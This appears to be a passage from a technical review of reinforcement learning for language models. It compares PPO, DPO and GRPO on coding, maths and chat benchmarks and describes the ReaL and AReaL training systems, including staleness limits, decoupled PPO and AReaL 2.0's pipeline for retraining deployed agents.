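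For the main CodeContests comparison, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. The public tests in the problem description were used to narrow these down to 10, which were then run on hidden tests. Code Llama 34B solved 22.4% of the test problems after PPO, 15.2% after SFT, 3.2% after iterative DPO and none after DPO, which had left it writing meaningless snippets. AlphaCode, a 41-billion-parameter system from 2022, had solved 16.4%, but it is a poor baseline for judging PPO because it started from a different model and SFT alone came within 1.2 points of it. AlphaCode also did better than the PPO model on the validation problems, solving 21.0% to its 19.7%. PPO's gain over SFT is a better measure, and it was large on both sets, at 7.2 points on the test problems and 9.4 on the validation problems.

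### A better algorithm or better data?

PPO and DPO learned from different programs in these experiments. With PPO, the model wrote new programs throughout training, over as many as 16 passes through the problems, and learned from their test results. On CodeContests, DPO made one pass over correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. On APPS, iterative DPO used five programs per problem, written by the base model. If none of the five was correct, the group used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. For hard problems, DPO therefore often had to learn from a program the model would have been unlikely to write, the kind of mismatch the group had found to hurt it. It is unclear from these results how much of PPO's lead came from the algorithm and how much from its supply of fresh, scored programs.

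A smaller test shows that DPO was more fragile than PPO. Xu and colleagues replaced the SFT reference model with the pretrained Code Llama 13B, whose programs were less like those in the preference data. DPO's score on APPS fell from 12.8% to 0.24%, while PPO's fell from 15.1% to 13.8%. This test is better evidence about distribution shift than the group's SafeRLHF results.

Xu and colleagues also concede that they didn't study how to train a robust reward model, which both PPO and iterative DPO depend on. They argue that this omission doesn't affect their conclusions, but it does limit how widely those conclusions apply. In the coding tasks, tests replaced the reward model. PPO made its largest gains on tasks that involved no human preferences and had an almost perfect reward. The evidence for its lead is weaker in dialogue, where it had to rely on a learned reward.

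### PPO and DPO with the same labels

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, ran a more even comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained the 13-billion-parameter chat model Tülu 2 on five preference datasets. For each dataset, DPO trained on the comparisons directly, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same comparisons and took its prompts from the same dataset. They averaged the scores on 11 benchmarks by category.

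| Category | PPO's average lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |
| Overall | +0.7 |

PPO had the better overall score on all five datasets, and the average difference was statistically significant. Its lead was most consistent in coding, where it scored higher on every dataset. PPO's average gain in safety came from one dataset, a collection of votes from the website Chatbot Arena, where DPO scored 67.3 and PPO 79.4. On the other four, PPO scored an average of 0.2 points lower on safety. Most of PPO's loss in truthfulness also came from a single dataset.

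The choice of data mattered much more than the choice of algorithm. With UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled comparisons, DPO scored 61.0 overall and PPO scored 62.2. PPO scored below 61.0 with each of the other four datasets.

Ivison and colleagues also took up the question Xu's team had left open by increasing the reward model from 13 to 70 billion parameters. The larger model was much better at picking the best of 16 responses, but using it in PPO raised the policy's overall score only from 62.2 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from one set of maths problems. A better reward model therefore doesn't guarantee a much better policy. Although PPO and DPO had the same labels, only PPO learned from its own fresh responses, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data source either.

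### What happens when DPO gets fresh data

Meta preferred DPO to PPO for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on tests of how well a model follows precise instructions, such as IFEval. This contradicts Xu's team, and Meta had the resources to tune PPO properly. But the paper gives no figures for the comparison and no details of the PPO runs, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the claim.

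Meta trained Llama 3 with DPO over six rounds rather than on a fixed dataset. In each round it collected new human comparisons and relied mainly on responses from the best recent models. It also added a term to the loss that keeps the preferred responses from becoming less likely. Llama 3 is therefore evidence for a stabilised form of DPO with regularly refreshed data.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of training on fresh responses. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and varied how often the model generating the responses was updated: never (offline), every few training steps (semi-online) or at every step (online). They compared these with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO without a critic. A program checked the maths answers, and a reward model scored the responses to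 ordinary chat prompts. GPT-4o judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks below.

| Method | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO (every 10 steps) | 57.2 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO was about as good as GRPO, and that both were far better than offline DPO. Since offline and online DPO have the same loss, most of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO seems to come from training on fresh responses. Fresh responses could also explain much of PPO's lead in the study by Wu's group. However, Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test PPO, and they used only one starting model.

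Their results are also hard to reconcile with the group's finding that iterative DPO made models worse at programming. Lanchantin's team worked on maths instead, and their training differed too. They updated the generating model much more often than once per pass through the data. They skipped problems where every response was wrong, whereas Xu's team brought in a solution from outside. Lanchantin's team also raised the Adam optimiser's epsilon setting, because DPO training often diverged without warning. Any of these could explain the difference in results.

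One of the group's recommendations for PPO, updating the reference model during training, also proved useful for online DPO. In their maths runs, Lanchantin and colleagues periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. When they left it fixed, responses became drastically shorter and rewards fell. They kept it fixed for chat, where training was less prone to collapse. This fits the group's finding that a moving reference model matters more on tasks with checkable answers than in dialogue.

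### GRPO and current practice

GRPO replaces the critic with a comparison between responses. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. If two of eight programs pass their tests, each of those two gets an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This is the same calculation as advantage normalisation, but within one prompt's responses instead of a whole batch. All the tokens in a response share one advantage, so GRPO can't tell a good step from a bad one within it.

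*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that dropping the critic saves close to half of a training run's memory. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO, which has no critic, in 2024 and used it for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Since then, open-source developers have largely abandoned critics, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* by Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026). The developers wanted simplicity and lower memory use, and they doubted the critic's accuracy.

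Training methods are still changing. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with on-policy distillation. In this method, a model generates its own responses during training, as in PPO, but learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each token instead of maximizing a reward. Companies have published less about how they train the leading closed models.

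The group's study has clearly influenced research. Ivison and Lanchantin both cite it, and *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) lists its three settings among the tricks that PPO requires. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, cites it for the finding that carefully tuned PPO is superior to DPO. The survey adds that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, citing Ivison and colleagues. But their results suggest the opposite, because PPO led by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback, the best of their five datasets, at least as much as on any other. The study's effect on developers is less clear. They returned to online reinforcement learning, in line with its findings, but after DeepSeek-R1 and mostly without PPO's critic.

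Some researchers now want to bring the critic back. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that methods with a critic learn more from a given number of responses. Wei and colleagues found that this depends on the batch size. They compared PPO's and GRPO's ways of estimating advantages in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, and kept the rest of the policy's objective the same. In maths, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024 or more. For agents doing long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two methods tied at 2,048.

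Wei and colleagues propose a trade-off between noise and bias as the explanation. GRPO's estimates are noisy but have no systematic error from a critic, and a large batch averages the noise away. A critic reduces the noise, but if PPO relies on the critic's predictions for unfinished responses, the errors in those predictions remain however large the batch is. Long tasks produce noisier estimates, so GRPO needs larger batches to catch up. Xu's team avoided most of this bias by using the critic only as a baseline to subtract from the final reward.

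The best choice therefore depends on how much compute it takes to generate responses. In the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time, 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

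## ReaL and AReaL: making reinforcement learning faster

Reinforcement learning for language models needs many GPUs, which spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. ReaL, from 2024, runs the same computations as an ordinary PPO system but arranges them better across the hardware, which speeds up training without changing what the model learns. AReaL, from 2025, generates responses and trains the model at the same time. This saves more time for models that reason at length, but the model then learns from responses generated by its older versions, so the group had to adapt PPO.

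### Why a fixed division of work wastes time

Developers split a large model's work across GPUs in three ways. Data parallelism gives each group of GPUs a copy of the model and a share of the data. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer, so the GPUs have to combine their partial results at every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, and each GPU passes its output to the next. This needs less communication than tensor parallelism, but some GPUs sit idle unless there is enough work to keep them all busy.

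PPO's six computations suit different mixes of data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. During generation, pipeline parallelism would require each new token to pass through every stage before the next could start, so ReaL tends to use tensor parallelism. Training processes whole responses, which ReaL can split into many small batches to keep all the pipeline stages busy.

Mei and colleagues found that existing systems lost time because they fixed the division of work in advance. Some split every model across the whole cluster in the same way, so the GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data. Others gave each model its own GPUs, but the reward model can't score responses until the actor has generated them, so its GPUs were idle during generation.

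### How ReaL finds a plan

ReaL moves model parameters between one computation and the next. For example, after generation, it can send the actor's parameters to different GPUs, or split them differently, before training starts. Each GPU receives its part from whichever source is fastest to reach. These transfers take little time compared with the rest of a round.

The harder problem is choosing a plan, which assigns each of the six computations a set of GPUs, a degree of each kind of parallelism and a number of pieces to cut the data into. With 64 GPUs, each computation has more than 500 options, so there are more than $500^6$, or about $10^{16}$, possible plans. Measuring one plan on real hardware takes several minutes.

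ReaL estimates the time instead. A language model is mostly a stack of identical layers, so ReaL times individual layers at several input sizes and calculates the rest. It then simulates the round, allowing two computations to overlap only if they use different GPUs and neither needs the other's output. The measurements take under 4 minutes per model, and each estimate takes a fraction of a millisecond. The estimates were within 25% of the real times and ranked the tested plans in the right order, which matters more for choosing a plan.

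To search the plans, ReaL uses Metropolis–Hastings, a method of random sampling. It starts from the plan with the lowest total time for the six computations, ignoring any overlap between them. It then picks one computation at random, changes its GPUs and its split, and switches to the new plan with probability

$$\min\big(1,\ e^{-\kappa\,(C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}})}\big)$$

where $C$ is a plan's estimated time, multiplied by a large penalty if the plan would run out of memory, and $\kappa$ controls how strict the search is. ReaL always switches to a faster plan. If $\kappa$ is 1 and times are in seconds, it switches to a plan that is 1 second slower 37% of the time, and to one that is 5 seconds slower 0.7% of the time. Accepting some slower plans helps the search leave a plan that no single change would improve. At the end, ReaL uses the fastest plan it has come across.

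The search isn't guaranteed to find the best plan. But on 8 GPUs, where Mei and colleagues could check every possibility, it reached over 95% of the best performance in 5 seconds and found the best plan within 10 minutes. There are more than $10^{24}$ plans for 1,024 GPUs, so ReaL first discards types of plan that are likely to be slow, such as those that use tensor parallelism across several machines.

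### ReaL's results and its limit

Mei and colleagues trained Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters on up to 128 GPUs. ReaL's throughput was up to 3.58 times that of the open-source systems they compared it with, including DeepSpeed-Chat, which the group had used as the basis for its earlier PPO baseline. They also ran a hand-made plan in ReaL, modelled on common pretraining practice. The plans ReaL found by search were 54% faster on average, and 81% faster when prompts and responses could total 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048.

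The comparison with the hand-made plan is the better test of the search, because differences between software packages don't affect it. But some of the gain came from CUDA graphs, which reduce the overhead of running a long series of GPU operations and are unrelated to moving parameters.

The best plan depended on the sizes of the models. When the actor and critic had 7 billion parameters each, ReaL trained them at the same time on separate GPUs. With a 70-billion-parameter actor, the smaller critic would have finished long before the actor, so ReaL trained them one after the other on the whole cluster. ReaL also works with methods besides PPO, and its plans for DPO, GRPO and ReMax were 87% faster on average than the hand-made plan.

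ReaL's estimates are only useful if each computation takes a predictable amount of time. Mei and colleagues list this as a limitation and give the example of response lengths that vary greatly during training. A reasoning model may solve one problem in a thousand tokens and need more than 20,000 for another, and its responses often get longer as training continues.

### AReaL: the path of one response

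In a synchronous system, training can't start until the last response in a batch is finished. If most responses take 2 minutes and one takes 10, many GPUs wait for 8 minutes. Adding GPUs doesn't help much, because each GPU then generates fewer responses at once and spends most of its time reading the model's weights from memory. Some earlier systems trained on one batch while generating the next, but they still waited for the longest response in each batch.

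AReaL, which the group built on ReaL's code, uses separate GPUs for generation and training. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, three-quarters of them did generation. A response passes through the system like this:

1. A controller takes a problem from the dataset and sends it to a rollout worker, which starts writing.
2. If the trainer finishes an update in the meantime, the worker pauses and loads the new parameters. It throws away the intermediate results it had stored for the text so far (the KV cache), recomputes them and continues writing.
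3. A reward service checks the finished answer. For a program, it runs unit tests.
4. The response and its reward go into a buffer.
5. Once the buffer holds a full batch, the trainer updates the model, using the oldest responses first and each response only once.
6. The controller tells the workers to load the new parameters.

Parts of the same response may therefore come from different versions of the model. Pausing mid-response raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter one. During training, AReaL packs responses of different lengths into groups with similar numbers of tokens, which raised throughput by about 30%.

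### How old the data may be

If generation runs too far ahead of training, the model learns from responses that no longer resemble its own. AReaL prevents this with a maximum staleness, $\eta$. It starts a new rollout only if

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts so far, including the new one, $B$ is the batch size, $i$ is the current version of the model, counting from 0, and the brackets mean rounding down.

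If $B = 4$, $i = 2$ and $\eta = 1$, the right side is 3. For the 16th rollout, the left side is 15/4 rounded down, which is also 3, so the rollout can start. For the 17th, the left side is 4, so it has to wait for version 3 of the model. The left side is the version that a rollout will help to train. Rollouts 1 to 4 train version 0, and rollouts 13 to 16 train version 3. If the 17th started now, version 2 would start generating it, but it would be used to train version 4, a gap of two versions.

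With $\eta = 0$, AReaL becomes a synchronous system. A small $\eta$ can still leave workers waiting for one very long response, so Fu and colleagues recommend larger values. They used 4 for code and 8 for maths.

### Decoupled PPO

Stale data causes trouble for PPO because the clipping range is centred on the policy that generated the response. Once the model has moved a token's probability outside that range, old data can undo what the model has recently learned but can't reinforce it. For a token generated with a probability of 0.10, the range is 0.08 to 0.12, as in the earlier example. If the model has since raised the probability to 0.16, a positive advantage has no effect, but a negative one can still push the probability down to 0.08.

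AReaL uses a version of PPO from earlier work that separates two roles. The behaviour policy, $\pi_{\text{behav}}$, is the one that wrote the response. The proximal policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, is the one that the update has to stay close to:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\, \min\Big(u_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(u_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\Big)\right], \qquad u_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{prox}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

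AReaL uses the model from just before the current training step as $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. In the example, the clipping range becomes 0.128 to 0.192, so the token can become either more or less likely. The fraction in front is 0.16/0.10, or 1.6, which gives the token extra weight because the old policy assigned it a lower probability than the recent one does.

The objective also works for responses generated by several versions of the model. Because each token follows a different stretch of text, one can define a single behaviour policy that matches the first version up to the first interruption, the second version after that, and so on. AReaL only needs the probability of each token at the time it was generated.

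Fu and colleagues call their algorithm PPO, but they turned off the critic and the reference model, so there was no KL penalty. The reward was 5 for a correct answer and −5 for a wrong one. They kept two of the group's three settings from 2024, advantage normalisation and large batches (512 prompts with 16 responses each). The third, a moving reference model, no longer applied.

### Does stale data hurt?

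Fu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with different staleness limits. Before training, the model scored 29.3% on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 84.3% on the easier MATH-500.

| Maximum staleness | AIME24, standard PPO | AIME24, decoupled | MATH-500, standard PPO | MATH-500, decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | – | 89.2 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 89.9 | 89.8 |
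| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 | 89.6 | 89.6 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 | 66.9 | 89.5 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 | 87.4 | 89.1 |
| Unlimited | 34.0 | 36.9 | 87.1 | 88.1 |

At a staleness of 4, the decoupled objective matched synchronous training, while standard PPO left the model worse than before training. The 19-point gap between the two objectives on AIME24 probably overstates the benefit. The group ran each setting only once, and standard PPO did much better with even older data, which suggests that its run at 4 went wrong. But the decoupled objective does seem to help, since it had the higher AIME24 score at every staleness level. Staleness still needs a limit, because without one the decoupled objective scored 5.1 points below synchronous training.

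### How much time AReaL saved

The main experiments used between 128 and 384 GPUs. Fu and colleagues tested the maths models on AIME24 and the coding models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. They compared AReaL with a synchronous version of itself and with verl, a leading synchronous open-source system. They estimated verl's training hours from its measured throughput.

| Model | AReaL's score | Synchronous score | AReaL's hours | Synchronous hours | verl's hours |
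|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, maths | 42.2 | 42.0 | 14.8 | 41.0 | 33.6 |
| 7B, maths | 63.1 | 63.0 | 25.4 | 57.7 | 52.1 |
| 14B, code | 58.1 | 56.7 | 21.9 | 48.8 | 44.4 |
| 32B, code | 61.0 | 61.2 | 31.1 | 51.1 | 46.4 |

The paper's headline speedup of 2.77 times is for the smallest model and compares AReaL with its own synchronous version. Verl was faster than that version in all four cases, so AReaL's speedup over verl was smaller, at about 2.3 times for the smallest model and 1.5 times for the largest. Accuracy was about the same in these tests, but on AIME25, the following year's problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 47.3 with AReaL and 50.0 with synchronous training.

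Most of the speedup may be possible with only slightly stale data. In a small test on 8 GPUs with shorter responses, raising the staleness limit from 0 to 1 increased throughput by 76%, while raising it from 1 to 16 added only another 9%. Longer responses vary more in length, so a higher limit may increase throughput more for them.

All these experiments used maths and programming problems with computer-checkable answers, and the model answered each in a single step. Fu and colleagues explicitly distinguish this work from preference-based RLHF, and their results provide little evidence about whether stale data is safe to use with a learned reward model. The AReaL software does support training on preferences, and includes examples of DPO and of training a reward model on HH-RLHF. Its developers have also used it for longer tasks. In February 2026 they announced a customer service agent that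 beat GPT-5 on the benchmark τ²-bench, though they also used a new way of producing synthetic training data, which may explain much of the result.

### What others adopted and changed

Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveyed 16 open-source libraries for asynchronous training and found that they had converged on the same basic design, with separate GPUs for generation and training and a buffer between them. AReaL isn't solely responsible for this convergence, since asynchronous training was already common in game-playing AI and other groups were trying it on language models at about the same time.

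Some projects have borrowed from AReaL directly. *Sherpa* (2026) used AReaL and its decoupled objective to train a language model to teach. AsyncWebRL's *Async System Design* describes a system that trains web agents and uses AReaL's code for limiting staleness. Verl added an option to generate one batch while training on the previous one, and its documentation, as reproduced by nano-verl, cites the AReaL paper.

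In *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026), workers finish their current small batch before loading new parameters, rather than interrupting it. This avoids recomputing the KV cache and ensures that a single version of the model writes each response. The system works with ordinary GRPO as long as the data is only slightly stale, and the paper doesn't claim that it tolerates older data as AReaL does. AReaL's 8-GPU test suggests that allowing slight staleness may often be enough.

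Di and Wu (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, point out a problem with correcting for stale data. Systems usually generate text with one program and train with another, and the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when the parameters are identical. In AReaL's objective, the fraction $\pi_{\text{prox}}/\pi_{\text{behav}}$ would reflect this mismatch as well as real changes in the policy. Separating the two requires the probability that the training program would have given the token under the old parameters, which asynchronous systems have often lost by the time they need it. Without it, a limit meant to control staleness also reacts to the mismatch. Di and Wu study ways to recover the missing values exactly and ways to approximate them that use fewer resources. AReaL's March 2026 release notes, on inclusionAI's *v1.0.2* page, list a correction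 for the mismatch.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0: training agents in use

Ant Group and Tsinghua released version 1.0 of AReaL in March 2026. It places a proxy between an agent and the training system, as GMT8 Press' *Ant Group teams up with Tsinghua University to release the stable version* (2026) explains. Developers can train an existing agent without rewriting it by changing the address it sends requests to.

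Version 2.0 followed in July and is designed to improve agents already in use. Yan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Generation Agentic Reinforcement Learning Systems Enable Self-Evolving Agents*, note that such agents normally stay the same until developers collect data, retrain the model and redeploy it. With AReaL 2.0, the agent keeps its own planning, tools and memory but sends its model requests to AReaL's gateway. A router sends all of a session's requests to the same data proxy, which records the conversation and tool calls and prepares them for training. Workers behind the proxy run the model and update it. Yan and colleagues connected an existing agent, Hermes, this way and describe how the parts fit together, but they don't report whether Hermes improved.

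AReaL 2.0 can only change the model's weights. Yan and colleagues propose a much broader system, starting with a standard record of every step an agent takes. It would include what the agent saw and did, what happened next, and any reward, even one that arrives later, such as a failed software test. A fuller data proxy would also capture memory use and human feedback, and could replay old sessions to test how a different model or prompt would have done. A control plane would then decide what to change. If the agent lacks a fact, adding it to memory may be enough. If it keeps choosing the wrong tool, its instructions may need editing. The system would retrain the model for failures that persist across many users and tasks.

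Yan and colleagues also call for safeguards. The proxy should remove sensitive information and enforce access rules before any data reaches training. Developers should check each update with replayed sessions and safety tests, release it to a small share of users first, and be able to restore the previous version. Yan and colleagues warn that some reward signals aren't safe to optimise directly. For example, a customer who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up.

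Training on live traffic makes these precautions more important, because a badly chosen reward can change an agent that people already rely on. But the prototype doesn't yet include replay testing, enforcement of each customer's privacy rules, or a control plane that can reverse a bad update.
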